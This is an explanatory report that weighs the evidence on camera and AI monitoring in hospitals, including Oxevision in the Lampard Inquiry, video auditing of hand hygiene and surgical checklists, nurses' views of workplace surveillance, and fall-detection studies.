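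Nina Ali, a solicitor who represents 120 victims in the Inquiry, said of Elise Sebastian's death that staff muted alerts and left Sebastian alone for nearly 30 minutes before someone found her unresponsive in her room. This is a lawyer's account on behalf of a client, not a finding by the Inquiry.

If Ali's account is right, the software detected something and staff failed to respond. That would be a serious failure, but it would not by itself show that the camera had replaced a visit. An investigator would also need to know how often staff were supposed to check the patient, whether they skipped a check, and whether they skipped it because they were relying on the system. Staff also missed observations on wards without cameras, so comparing the timing of visits before and after installation would be useful.

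Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at the manufacturer, LIO, gave the opposite view in October 2025, telling the Inquiry that the system had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents. She cited 1,774 incidents in which it had helped staff respond when a patient could otherwise have come to serious harm, and said it also freed staff from paperwork.

The 1,774 incidents can't show how many injuries the system prevented. Staff might have found some of the patients involved at the next round, and others might not have come to harm. A count of successes also leaves out the emergencies the system missed and any visits staff skipped because of it.

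Archibald's review of individual cases has the opposite limitation. She saw no direct link between Oxevision and better care for any of the patients, but their cases came from the Inquiry's "illustrative cases", which it selected to investigate problems in care. Patients saved by an alert would be unlikely to be among them. Her finding is evidence that Oxevision did not make up for poor care in those cases, but it cannot establish how often the system helps.

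Nobody has a reliable total of deaths to compare such cases with. The Lampard Inquiry's *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026) reported that the number of patients who died under the care of Essex trusts was still uncertain and might never be known exactly. By then the Inquiry had identified 147 illustrative cases. Comparing death rates with and without Oxevision would require a complete list of deaths and records of which rooms had working cameras.

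Counsel Rebecca Harris said it was for the chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, to decide at the end of the Inquiry whether the staff's accounts amounted to systemic failings. Lampard planned to hear more evidence, including from EPUT and LIO, in October 2026 and then consider whether to make interim recommendations. Before those hearings, Smith and Ali called for an end to the system's use.

### What monitoring is like for patients

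The most plausible benefit for patients is better sleep. A nurse who opens a door or switches on a light every hour may wake the patient each time, and a camera reading avoids this. Donnelly said that a patient might sleep through the night if staff did fewer one-to-one observations, but that a patient who went longer without seeing anyone might feel that staff were not looking after them properly.

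The same patient may find a camera less intrusive than a torch in the doorway during a calm week, but find a visit comforting during a crisis, even if it interrupts sleep. A fixed policy of replacing night visits with camera readings would suit this patient in calm weeks but fail them in a crisis.

Cameras distress some patients. Smith said that her daughter's illness made her deeply uncomfortable with cameras and afraid that people were spying on her, yet there was no clear record that anyone had considered how a camera in her bedroom would affect her. Being watched in bed may retraumatise survivors of abuse. If such patients avoid their bedrooms, they lose the only fairly private place on the ward, and the system can no longer monitor them.

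Cozens accepted part of this criticism, saying the platform might not be suitable for everyone. When counsel asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered "Possibly, yes". The remaining disagreement is over whether staff can reliably identify the patients monitoring would harm, and whether they will switch it off for them.

Patients may also misunderstand what the system does. Hat Porter, a researcher who represents the campaign group Stop Oxevision, told the Inquiry that promotional material called the camera an "optical sensor" and that hospitals relied on posters to explain it. Some patients may not object because they do not realise the device is a camera, while others may wrongly believe that someone is watching live video all night. Donnelly agreed that people given incomplete information might take a different view of what was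 acceptable than if they had been fully informed.

There is little research on how patients experience the cameras. Most of the studies that Donnelly and Christodoulou reviewed did not focus on this, though some included interviews with patients or staff. The two reviewers praised a qualitative study by Dewa and colleagues for involving patient advisers in the analysis. A 2026 paper on an Australian workshop adds little, because it recorded participants' expectations in 2021 rather than their experience.

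### The studies of assaults and self-harm

Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust, in the English Midlands, supplied much of the early evidence that Oxevision reduces harm. Donnelly and Christodoulou explained each study to the Lampard Inquiry.

In the first study, published in 2022, Ndebele and colleagues compared incidents involving 31 patients on a 12-bedroom psychiatric intensive care unit for men in the 12 months before and the 12 months after installation. They reported fewer assaults and less use of rapid tranquilisation, in which staff give a drug to calm an acutely disturbed patient. The drop in bedroom assaults was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it.

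This pattern is a little surprising because Oxevision watches bedrooms, where any effect from its alerts should be clearest. Bedroom assaults may have been too rare to show a change, or staff may have changed how they worked across the whole unit. With only 31 patients and no comparison ward, the results could also have changed a lot if one or two violent patients left. Two of the authors worked for Oxehealth, and an Oxehealth employee helped compile and analyse the data. The authors acknowledged the small sample and lack of a control group, and Donnelly considered the study a useful starting point but weak evidence.

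In a second study, from 2024, Ndebele and colleagues followed one female and one male ward that installed Oxevision and compared them with control wards that did not. They reported statistically significant relative reductions of 44% in bedroom self-harm and 48% in one form of it.

On the wards with Oxevision, however, self-harm fell by only 22%. The rest of the 44% came from an increase on the control wards. The calculation works like this:

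Relative rate = (rate after ÷ rate before with Oxevision) ÷ (rate after ÷ rate before on control wards)

The rate on the wards with cameras fell by 22%, to 0.78 times its level before installation. A 44% reduction relative to the control wards means that 0.78 is 0.56 times the equivalent figure for those wards. The control wards' rate must therefore have risen to about 0.78 ÷ 0.56 = 1.39 times its earlier level, an increase of 39%.

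This calculation is legitimate if the Oxevision wards would also have had 39% more self-harm without the system. The researchers said they had chosen control wards with similar patients, size and ways of working. But they did not assign the system at random, and nobody explained why self-harm rose on the control wards. If one very unwell patient caused the rise, it is no guide to what would have happened on the Oxevision wards. Chua and colleagues argued in an editorial that comparing a decrease on one ward with an increase on another exaggerated the benefit, and Christodoulou called this a fair statement.

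Donnelly said a 22% reduction in self-harm across many Oxevision wards would have been more impressive if many control wards had all seen a rise, because it would have gone against a general trend. With so few wards, Donnelly said, much of the 44% came from the unexplained increase in the control group.

The 22% reduction was not statistically significant either, because the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, included both decreases and increases in self-harm. This can happen even with many incidents. If a hypothetical ward had 100 incidents one year and 78 the next, and each incident were independent, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 42% decrease to a 5% increase. Real incidents are not independent, since one patient may account for dozens, so the uncertainty would be larger.

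Oxevision may reduce self-harm by a worthwhile amount, but the studies together do not establish that it does. They also come from the same trust, so even if Oxevision did reduce harm there, a ward with fewer staff or different kinds of patients might not get the same result.

### The meta-analysis and its critics

Kekic and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis of incident reports from six NHS mental health trusts, looking at self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquilisation after the trusts introduced Oxevision. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, which can reveal an effect that each study alone is too small to detect.

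The work first appeared in 2023, but the journal retracted it. Some of the authors worked for Oxehealth and had given the company as their employer, but they had not repeated this in the conflicts of interest section. The journal hid authors' names and employers from its reviewers, so the reviewers could not have known. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. An extended version appeared in 2026, and the retraction over disclosure is not a reason to dismiss it.

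Its method is a bigger concern because, according to Christodoulou, it assumed that every study was estimating the same underlying effect and that results differed only because of random error. The paper gives figures for each trust and ward but includes no formal test of how much the effects differed.

This assumption can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose one hospital finds that self-harm falls to 0.6 times its earlier rate, and another finds that it rises to 1.1 times. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale that researchers use for such ratios.

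| Assumption | Combined rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The true effect is the same in both hospitals | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| The true effect can differ between hospitals | 0.81 | 0.45 to 1.47 |

If the system has the same effect in every hospital, it appears to reduce self-harm by 19%, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the effect varies between hospitals, the average could be anything from a large reduction to a large increase. The second assumption is more realistic because the hospitals' results differ far more than random error would explain. Psychiatric wards also differ in their patients, staffing and use of alerts, which probably changes the system's effect.

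In *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), the campaign group Stop Oxevision also links to a critique of the meta-analysis. According to the critique's title, the meta-analysis found no statistically significant association with four of the five safety measures. If that is right, the evidence for a general improvement in safety is weak. When researchers test five independent measures and none has really changed, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% threshold.

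The system may still have affected the other four measures, but the data cannot distinguish a benefit from no change or, in some cases, from harm. Kekic and colleagues described only a "promising association" and called for studies with stronger controls. Pooling the before-and-after studies could not correct their weaknesses, and Christodoulou agreed that readers should treat the findings with caution.

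### The savings depend on fewer observations

LIO and the trusts describe Oxevision as an addition to standard care, but the economic studies find large savings mainly because they assume staff will spend less time on one-to-one observation.

Malcolm and colleagues published two of these studies, one on acute and older adult wards and another on psychiatric intensive care. They built models that added up the costs of care with and without the system, using estimates of its effects from other research. Those estimates were very uncertain:

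| | Acute adult wards | Psychiatric intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in one-to-one hours | 20% | 7% |
| Least favourable end of the confidence interval | 13% increase | 41% increase |
| Result when the model leaves out this reduction | No longer saves money | Saving falls from about £72,000 to £1,140 per ward per year |

Nearly all of the saving in intensive care came from an effect that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Malcolm and colleagues tested this and reported it, but the first study's discussion stated that the system "was shown to save costs" on acute wards. Christodoulou thought this wording could have been more cautious.

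The £72,000 saving also depends on the hourly cost of staff time. The intensive care model used £30 an hour for one-to-one observation at night. At that rate, 2,400 hours of extra work a year, or about six and a half hours a night, would cancel the saving. Archibald remarked that a ward almost needs someone to carry the device, which suggests that the extra work could reach that level unless the person can do other useful work at the same time.

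Saving staff time saves money only if the ward can then spend less on staff. The first study gave the example of hiring fewer agency workers while keeping staffing safe. A ward that uses no agency workers cannot simply cut its permanent nurses' pay by 20% when they have fewer observations to do. The nurses could spend more time talking to patients, which might be worth more than the money but would not appear as a cash saving.

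Observation hours can fall without cameras replacing in-person checks. If the system helped a patient sleep and recover sooner, doctors might safely end one-to-one observation earlier. A better record of quiet nights might also reassure them. But the hours could also fall because staff left high-risk patients alone too soon. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure self-harm, the time staff spent talking to patients, and patients' own experience along with the hours.

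In another Coventry and Warwickshire study, enhanced observation on two dementia wards fell by 71% after the trust installed the system. The trust had also changed its policy during the study, which makes the drop in hours hard to interpret, so the authors did not analyse it further.

The other two economic studies are weaker. A York Health Economics Consortium report gave no measure of uncertainty and relied on an analysis by Oxehealth, whose underlying data the consortium did not see. A paper by Buckley and colleagues had similar problems, and its journal retracted it on 15 July 2026, a week before the statisticians gave evidence. The journal cited inconsistent data sources, poorly justified assumptions and an inadequate response to the risk of bias. It also noted that Buckley and colleagues did not have the clinical data from all five studies behind their model. They all agreed with the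 retraction.

According to the funding statement in Buckley's paper, the company was jointly involved in the decision to publish. Christodoulou said this was unusual for a paper with no company staff among its authors, because an outside party could block the publication of an unwelcome result.

All four economic studies had declared conflicts of interest and reported a financial benefit. There is no independent study to compare them with, so nobody can say how much the funding influenced the results. A hospital should in any case recalculate the savings for its own wards, because the benefits would be smaller if many patients declined monitoring, while the licence fee might stay the same. Widespread refusal is more likely at EPUT now that it leaves the system off until a patient agrees.

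### What the reviews concluded

Two systematic reviews reached similar conclusions about the wider evidence. In one, published in *BMC Medicine* in 2024, Griffiths and colleagues found 32 studies of surveillance technology in inpatient and acute mental health care. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence that the technology was achieving its aims, such as improving safety and reducing costs.

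Nine of the 32 studies declared a conflict of interest, including eight of the nine studies that examined vision-based monitoring. Companies often help to study their own products, and Donnelly said such work could be very good. Researchers can reduce the risk of bias by publishing their analysis plan in advance, or by having someone analyse the results without knowing which wards had the system. Donnelly and Christodoulou did not detect a systematic difference between papers with and without conflicts, but they had too few comparable studies to give a firm answer.

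The consultancy SQW carried out the other review for the Care Quality Commission in August 2025. It was a rapid review, with less time for searching and analysis, and SQW added interviews with 11 stakeholders. SQW also found limited evidence, some of it from studies of low or moderate quality. Much of the material came either from organisations with an interest in the technology or from groups campaigning against it. The evidence covered clinical efficiency more than patients' outcomes and experiences.

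Donnelly and Christodoulou were slightly more favourable. They found "low to moderate support" for the idea that vision-based monitoring may improve some safety outcomes, but substantial uncertainty about the size of any effect and whether the technology caused it. They found no strong, independent evidence that Oxevision was clinically effective, acceptable to patients or good value for money.

Hospitals have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust piloted Oxevision and decided not to adopt it, partly because the evidence was weak and partly because it already had other technology for some of the same tasks. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys kept the system but was reviewing it in July 2026, and withdrawal was one option.

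No one has run a randomised trial of Oxevision in mental health wards. Fiona Scolding, the company's barrister, asked the statisticians whether such trials were especially difficult in this setting. Psychiatric wards have fewer patients than general hospitals, some patients cannot give informed consent, and withholding a treatment known to work would be unethical. Donnelly agreed there would be challenges. But she distinguished between treatments with compelling evidence of benefit, where the ethical objection applies, and those whose benefit is still uncertain.

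Researchers could test the system without permanently denying it to anyone by randomly choosing which wards receive it first and comparing them with wards still waiting. All the wards would have to keep the same schedule of in-person checks, and the researchers would need to verify that staff carried them out. Otherwise, a benefit from the alerts could hide the harm from missed checks, or the reverse.

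## How staff behave when cameras watch their work

A camera that covers a hospital bed also records the staff who come to it. Some hospitals use cameras to check whether staff wash their hands or complete safety checklists. Compliance, or how often staff follow a rule when it applies, can rise sharply after such a system starts. Patients benefit only if staff keep following the rule and the rule covers what protects patients.

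### Three reasons compliance can rise

Staff may follow a rule because they know someone is watching. This is the Hawthorne effect, and it can fade once people forget the camera or stop expecting anyone to look at the video. Feedback can also change behaviour, even in staff who are not affected by being filmed. For example, a nurse may try harder after learning that staff on the unit washed their hands on only half the required occasions. Some of the new behaviour may become habit and continue after the feedback and cameras are gone.

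A hospital that installs cameras and a scoreboard on the same day cannot tell their effects apart. It would have to introduce and remove them one at a time. It would also need a way to track hand cleaning that works without the cameras and that staff barely notice, such as counters in gel dispensers combined with door sensors. The table shows invented results for one ward.

| Stage | Compliance | What the stage shows |
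|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 40% | Starting point |
| Cameras without feedback | 45% | Awareness adds 5 points |
| Cameras with feedback | 75% | Feedback adds 30 points |
| Cameras, feedback switched off | 60% | Half the gain from feedback disappears |
| Cameras removed | 55% | 15 points remain as habit |

The last stage would have to run for months, because a new habit can fade slowly. The hospital would also need comparison wards, preferably chosen at random.

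*The impact of real-time computerised video analysis and feedback on hand hygiene* (Ghosh, Lacey and colleagues, 2011) describes a study that put camera units above the sinks of a 28-bed surgical ward. Software checked whether staff followed every step of a hand-washing protocol. The units gave no feedback for one week, then showed staff their results on a screen for four weeks. For another five weeks, staff also received a printed report at their weekly meeting. In the final week, the researchers switched the feedback off.

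That final week could show an immediate drop in technique, but it was too short to show whether good technique had become a habit. The study also could not isolate the effect of staff knowing they were being watched, because the units were already above the sinks during the first week.

The timing of feedback may matter too. *The effects of immediate and delayed feedback on hand hygiene compliance* (Gavrieli, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues, 2015) compared two children's intensive care units. Staff in one unit received delayed feedback while staff in the other received both delayed and immediate feedback, and the first unit got immediate feedback later. Staggering the changes helps to separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback. But the 8,159 observations were made by people rather than cameras, and the observers' presence may have affected behaviour at every stage.

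### Hand hygiene on video

Hospitals usually measure hand hygiene by sending someone to watch. The observers in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* doubted their own results because they suspected that staff washed their hands more often during an audit. All the hospitals in that study tried to keep the observers' purpose secret, but the observers found this difficult. The study cites evidence that observers should stay on a unit for no more than 10 to 20 minutes at a time, whereas a camera can stay all day.

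*Using High-Technology to Enforce Low-Technology Safety Measures* (Armellino, Hussain and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of cameras with human auditors in a 17-bed intensive care unit in New York. According to Relias Media's *Cameras Help Monitor Compliance, Reduce Patient Falls*, a door sensor triggered the recording, and an outside company assessed the video and sent feedback to the unit. The auditors passed staff who cleaned their hands on entering or leaving a room. Hallway boards displayed the unit's results.

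| Period | Compliance |
|---|---|
| 16 weeks of video without feedback | Less than 10% |
| First 16 weeks with feedback | 81.6% |
| Next 75 weeks with feedback | 87.9% |

The cameras were already running during the first 16 weeks, so filming alone did not make staff comply. Feedback is the most likely reason for the jump in compliance, although a board in the hallway also reminds staff that someone is watching them. The effect lasted well over a year, so a brief burst of enthusiasm probably does not explain it.

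However, the feedback never stopped, so the study cannot show whether staff formed a habit. It also had no comparison unit. The starting figure may be very low partly because a nurse who used gel out of the cameras' view would be counted as non-compliant. Compliance alone does not show that fewer patients caught infections. *Evolution of the digital operating room*, a review of video in surgery, suggests that longer studies of infection rates might justify installing such systems.

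Feedback that staff received only once had much less effect in a 16-bed intensive care unit in Beer Sheva, Israel. For *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* (2022), Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues first had people observe staff for a year, in 2017, over live closed-circuit television (CCTV) that was not recorded. Infection-control nurses then observed staff openly and told each person immediately afterwards how they had done. Other observers also watched openly but gave no feedback. The researchers returned to CCTV from July 2019 to June 2020.

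Compliance was 64.8% when a visible observer gave feedback and 63.8% when a visible observer did not. On CCTV, it was about 42% both before and after these observation periods. An observer in the room therefore seems to have raised compliance by more than 20 percentage points, and feedback added almost nothing. Staff knew that someone might be watching them on CCTV, but the cameras had been there for months and evidently affected them less than a visible observer did.

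The unchanged total on CCTV hides large changes in when staff cleaned their hands:

| Occasion | CCTV before feedback | CCTV after feedback | Visible observer without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before touching the patient | 54.5% | 32.7% | 52.1% |
| Before a sterile task | 13.0% | 51.6% | 35.8% |
| After contact with body fluids | 24.6% | 47.8% | 77.9% |
| After touching the patient | 68.6% | 58.9% | 77.8% |
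| After touching the patient's surroundings | 57.7% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
| All occasions | 41.5% | 42.0% | 63.8% |

The nurses' feedback had emphasised sterile tasks. Staff compliance before those tasks rose fourfold, but compliance before they touched a patient fell by about 22 points. Livshiz-Riven and colleagues think the feedback probably shifted staff's attention from patient contact to sterile tasks.

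The mix of occasions observed also differed between the two CCTV periods. Contact with body fluids made up 34% of them before the feedback and only 10% after it. If the mix had stayed as it was in the first period, compliance would have risen from 41.5% to about 45%. With the later mix in both periods, it would have fallen from about 54% to 42%. The change can therefore look like a small improvement or a substantial decline, depending on how much weight each type of occasion receives. The mix does not explain the effect of visible observers, because compliance in their presence is still about 64% with the later mix.

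Some of the changes may have been unrelated to feedback, because the final period included the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and staff turnover was high during the study. Also, only 54 of the occasions in the first period involved a sterile task. The study is stronger evidence that people behave differently in front of an observer than that advice about one task worsens performance on another.

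### Software that counts hand washing

Watching video takes a lot of labour. Armellino's auditors assessed 298,860 entries and exits from a single unit in the final 75 weeks, or about 570 a day, whereas the observers in Beer Sheva assessed 700 occasions in a year. Software can make monitoring on the larger scale affordable.

In 2017, Albert Haque and colleagues at Stanford used depth sensors to follow people around a hospital unit and check whether they used a gel dispenser. Their system measured hand-hygiene compliance more accurately than ward observers or badges that detect when someone is near a dispenser. Observers can watch only part of a unit, and badges don't detect whether a person standing beside a dispenser used it.

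Singh and colleagues tested a similar approach in *Automatic detection of hand hygiene using computer vision technology* (2020). They installed 16 depth sensors on one hospital unit and compared the results from the software and from human observers with images labeled by people. The software detected 92.1% of dispenser uses, while the observers detected 85.2%. Its specificity was 98.3%, slightly below the observers' 99.4%.

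These figures are good enough to follow a ward's compliance from month to month, but judging individuals by them could be unfair. Suppose a nurse cleans their hands on 90 of 100 required occasions. With the error rates from Singh's study, the software would record about 83. A hospital with an 85% target would then wrongly classify the nurse as non-compliant. If the camera's view of one dispenser is poor, the nurses who work nearest to it will be marked down most.

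Detecting the use of a dispenser is easier than measuring compliance with hand-hygiene rules. To calculate compliance, the software must recognise every occasion that required clean hands, including the moment between touching a bed rail and touching a drip line. It must also distinguish staff from visitors, who may have different duties. A door sensor avoids much of this difficulty by counting only entries and exits, but it misses what staff do at the bedside.

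A system that gives staff feedback only on how often they wash their hands may count a quick rub the same as a thorough wash. This could encourage them to wash more often but less carefully. *The impact of automatic video auditing with real-time feedback*, by Lacey, Zhou and colleagues, therefore examined both the quantity and the quality of hand washing in a hospital.

### Recording in operating rooms

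Surgical teams go through a World Health Organization checklist before anaesthesia (the sign-in), before the first incision (the time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (the sign-out). Proper use can reduce deaths and complications, but teams often skip items.

In 2016, Frank Overdyk and colleagues published a cluster-randomised trial in which auditors remotely watched video of a suite of 23 operating rooms. In the rooms assigned to feedback, teams received updates on their checklist progress and performance through display boards and text messages. The other rooms received no feedback until a later period, when all the rooms received it.

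Feedback greatly increased compliance with the checklist. In scheduled surgery, it also shortened the time between one patient leaving and the next arriving.

The trial separates the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing one is watched better than the hand-hygiene studies do. Auditors had to watch every room to score it, so both groups were on camera and the difference between them came from the feedback. Surgeons and nurses who worked in both kinds of room could have carried the new behaviour between them, which would have made the difference look smaller than it was. As in Armellino's study, the researchers did not withdraw the feedback to see whether the new behaviour lasted. They measured compliance and speed, not patients' complications.

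Both studies come from the New York hospital system now called Northwell Health. It later extended video auditing across its 23 hospitals and credits the method with fewer surgical site infections, better compliance and faster work. Northwell changed how it managed the units at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from those results how much the cameras contributed.

The OR Black Box, a recorder developed in Toronto, combines video of the room and the operation with sound and the patient's vital signs. Analysts use the recordings to work out how problems arose. In *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study*, Jung and colleagues (2020) examined 132 planned keyhole operations and found a median of 20 errors and 138 distracting sounds per operation.

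Such detail can show a hospital where to improve. However, most of those errors probably did no harm, and the study did not test whether recording operations led to fewer complications. Researchers would need a randomised trial with thousands of patients to find out, because serious complications are uncommon in many operations.

Recordings also let a hospital compare its paperwork with what staff actually did. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses research by Rennie and colleagues on a Belgian vascular surgery team that reported following the time-out more fully than observation showed. Turley and Brindle see the gap as a guide to where the team can improve, rather than as proof of dishonesty. People who have run through the same checklist hundreds of times may sincerely believe they covered every item.

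### How a score can improve without safer care

The most direct problem is that staff put their effort into what the camera counts. In a hypothetical ward, staff should clean their hands 1,000 times a week, half at the door and half at the bedside, and they do so 40% of the time in both places. The hospital then installs cameras that count hand cleaning only at the door. Compliance rises to 80% there but falls to 30% at the bedside, because busy nurses feel they have already cleaned their hands.

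| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance on the hospital's dashboard | 40% | 80% |
| Compliance on all occasions | 40% | 55% |
| Missed occasions at the door | 300 | 100 |
| Missed occasions at the bedside | 300 | 350 |
| Relative risk of infection | 1,800 | 1,850 |

The last row assumes that missing an occasion at the bedside, such as before handling a drip line, is five times as dangerous as missing one at the door. Under that assumption, patients are slightly worse off even though the dashboard score has doubled. If both were equally dangerous, the risk would have fallen by a quarter. A hospital therefore needs to know which occasions matter most before deciding where to put the cameras.

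The changes in Beer Sheva are evidence that compliance can rise on some occasions while falling on others. But a nurse gave the feedback there, and the cause of the decline is uncertain. Whether automated cameras produce the same shift is unknown.

Call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, have described similar pressure from a system that times their calls. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), they said workplace surveillance and AI put speed and cost ahead of quality and safety. Seven current and former nurses said colleagues who spent more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faced criticism or a performance meeting, according to KVIA's republished version, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026).

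The seven accounts show how a time limit could discourage a nurse from asking one more question, though they are too few to establish how common the problem is. These nurses answer telephones and no camera is involved, but cameras in an operating room could create the same conflict if managers used them to shorten the time between patients. A team might then complete every checklist item but rush the conversation the checklist is supposed to start.

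Staff may also concentrate on tasks that look good on video. A camera can record that a nurse stood beside a bed for five minutes, but without sound it cannot show whether the nurse comforted a frightened patient or filled in a form. If managers reward visible activity, nurses may spend less time preparing medicines away from the bedside or thinking through a patient's symptoms. This risk is plausible, but none of the camera studies described here measured it.

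Cameras could lead staff to report fewer errors because they fear discipline. Fear of blame is a familiar reason for not reporting mistakes, and a nurse who expects a manager to search the video may decide not to draw attention to a near miss. The hospital could then mistake a drop in reports for a drop in errors. Cameras could also increase reporting, because a nurse who knows that the camera recorded the event may think it safer to report it.

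No study described here compared error reports before and after hospitals began filming staff, so any claim that filming makes staff report more or fewer errors is conjecture. A hospital could test this by having independent reviewers look for errors in a sample of recordings, then checking what share of those errors staff had reported. If that share fell after managers started using video in disciplinary cases, fear of discipline would be a likely explanation.

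### How nurses experience being monitored

*AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), an article in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said AI tracked their behaviour. This suggests that many nurses believe they are monitored, but the figure does not measure how many work in front of cameras, because location badges, medication scanners and records of who opened a patient's file can also track behaviour. The figure also does not show whether monitoring changed how nurses cared for patients. It could be too high for nurses generally if those who disliked monitoring were more likely to answer.

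Wells and Park's report for the AI Now Institute gives more detail about a much smaller group. They held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to the Chinese financial news service Gelonghui (格隆汇), in *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). All the participants belonged to the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell from this sample how common these experiences are or how they differ between types of hospital.

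Nurses said that hospitals often introduced AI without explaining what would change, and that it was unclear who was responsible if something went wrong. Some complaints were about Timpani, a scheduling program that had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. HCA Healthcare, which uses Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, replied that the opinions of 16 union members could not measure the software's effectiveness, and that Timpani had saved nursing managers a great deal of time.

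The nurses' experiences and HCA's claim about managers' time can both be true, because a scheduling program can save a manager hours and still give a nurse a bad week. A small study can also find problems that don't show up in a company's averages, but it can't show how common those problems are.

The report is open about its point of view. Wells and Park call AI a "marketing term", dispute that the United States has a nurse shortage and blame staffing problems on cost-cutting. AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes the institute's health research as independent and "action-oriented". The choice of participants probably strengthens the criticism. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, National Nurses United has campaigned against AI in hospitals, arguing that it raises false alarms, misses things a nurse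 would notice and worsens care for patients from underserved communities.

Wells and Park closely examine three products: Oxevision, Timpani and the charting software of Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Only Oxevision uses cameras, so their work is better evidence of how some American nurses experience AI at work than of how cameras affect behaviour on a ward.

Part of the dispute is about how employers use the data. A union representative quoted in *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’* (Becker's Hospital Review) said that management software used information about nurses to make inaccurate decisions about staffing and patient care, apparently to reduce labour costs. The Michigan Health & Hospital Association disagreed with the union's description of AI as surveillance. Nurses at 17 HCA hospitals have won contract protections on AI. Some union agreements require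 a hospital to tell nurses when it introduces AI, but the representative said hospitals did not always comply.

A nurse could reasonably accept a camera that alerts staff when a patient falls but object if a manager uses the same video to time breaks. Researchers would miss this distinction if they surveyed nurses only on whether they support AI cameras.

### Recordings used for learning

Surgical teams have accepted detailed recording when they helped interpret it. Van Dalen, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room*, recorded 35 keyhole operations in Amsterdam. Afterwards, the surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses met to discuss a report based on the recording. Of the 81 team members who took part, 98% recommended using the recorder in this way.

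This is strong support from the participants, but they worked in one hospital and had agreed to be studied, so the staff most worried about recording may have stayed away. Their satisfaction also does not show that later operations were safer. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that health workers always reject cameras.

How the Amsterdam hospital used the recordings probably mattered. The researchers assessed the privacy risks before they started, and the team discussed its work, so a junior nurse could explain why a step went wrong. The nurse would not have that chance if a score were sent to a manager instead. *Evolution of the digital operating room* describes similar reviews, in which people from several professions look for problems such as poor organisation, and recommends that hospitals use the findings constructively.

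Colleagues can give feedback without a camera. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues (2022) set out to test whether staff would accept immediate feedback from peers who had watched them use the surgical checklist. Peers can explain a mistake and notice a good conversation that a compliance score leaves out. But their presence brings back the Hawthorne effect, and they cannot watch every operation.

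A hospital could combine the two by using software to measure the whole unit and having colleagues discuss a few recordings. It would have to keep those recordings out of routine performance reviews and agree on any exceptions in advance, such as videos showing deliberate abuse. If a manager used even one debriefing video to discipline someone for an honest mistake, the Amsterdam team's 98% would not reliably predict how staff felt about the next recording.

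## Whether camera monitoring reduces falls

A camera could reduce falls by bringing a nurse to the bed sooner, or by making staff more careful because they know it is recording. A ward's fall rate reflects both effects. Changes in that rate are hard to interpret because falls are rare and hospitals seldom assign cameras at random. The companies that make the systems also took part in much of the research.

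### The South Korean cohort

Lee and colleagues compared admissions to the ward in Chuncheon before and after it installed AI-PAM. They left out 2022, when staff were getting used to the system. Each group had 3,002 admissions:

| | Before AI-PAM | With AI-PAM |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-days (approximate) | 15,600 | 16,700 |
| Falls | 20 | 17 |
| Falls per 1,000 patient-days | 1.286 | 1.017 |
| Falls with injury | 4 | 6 |
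| Falls with injury per 1,000 patient-days | 0.257 | 0.359 |

The fall rate was 21% lower with the system, but four or five more falls would have erased the difference. With so few falls, the true change could plausibly be anything from a 59% decrease to a 51% increase.

The injury rate was 40% higher with the system, but this figure is even less certain because there were only ten injuries in total. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 61% decrease to a fivefold increase. Lee and colleagues had no data on how quickly nurses responded to alerts, so they could not check whether help arrived sooner after a fall.

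The researchers may have failed to detect a benefit because they counted only falls in incident reports, and a camera can reveal a fall that nobody would otherwise have reported. If staff missed one fall in ten without cameras and none with them, the recorded rate would rise by 11% even if the number of falls stayed the same.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because in 2020 and 2021 the hospital restricted family visits and moved patients with COVID-19 to isolation wards. Patients could have fallen more often with fewer visitors there to steady them, or less often if nurses checked on them more.

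At least one author works for Geomexsoft, which makes AI-PAM. The paper reports no significant benefit, so the company's involvement is less of a concern than it would be in a study with impressive results.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Lee and colleagues also calculated odds ratios, dividing the odds of a fall with the system by the odds without it, so a ratio below 1 means lower odds of a fall with the system. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.823 (95% confidence interval 0.445 to 1.617). After they adjusted for age, body mass index and the Morse Fall Scale, a score that nurses use to rate a patient's risk of falling, the odds ratio rose to 1.476 (0.649 to 3.596).

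This reversal is hard to explain as a harmful effect that lower risk among the monitored patients had hidden, because their recorded risk was higher. Nurses had rated 140 of the monitored admissions as high risk, compared with 36 of the earlier ones. When a higher-risk group has about as many falls as a lower-risk group, adjusting for risk should normally make the system look better.

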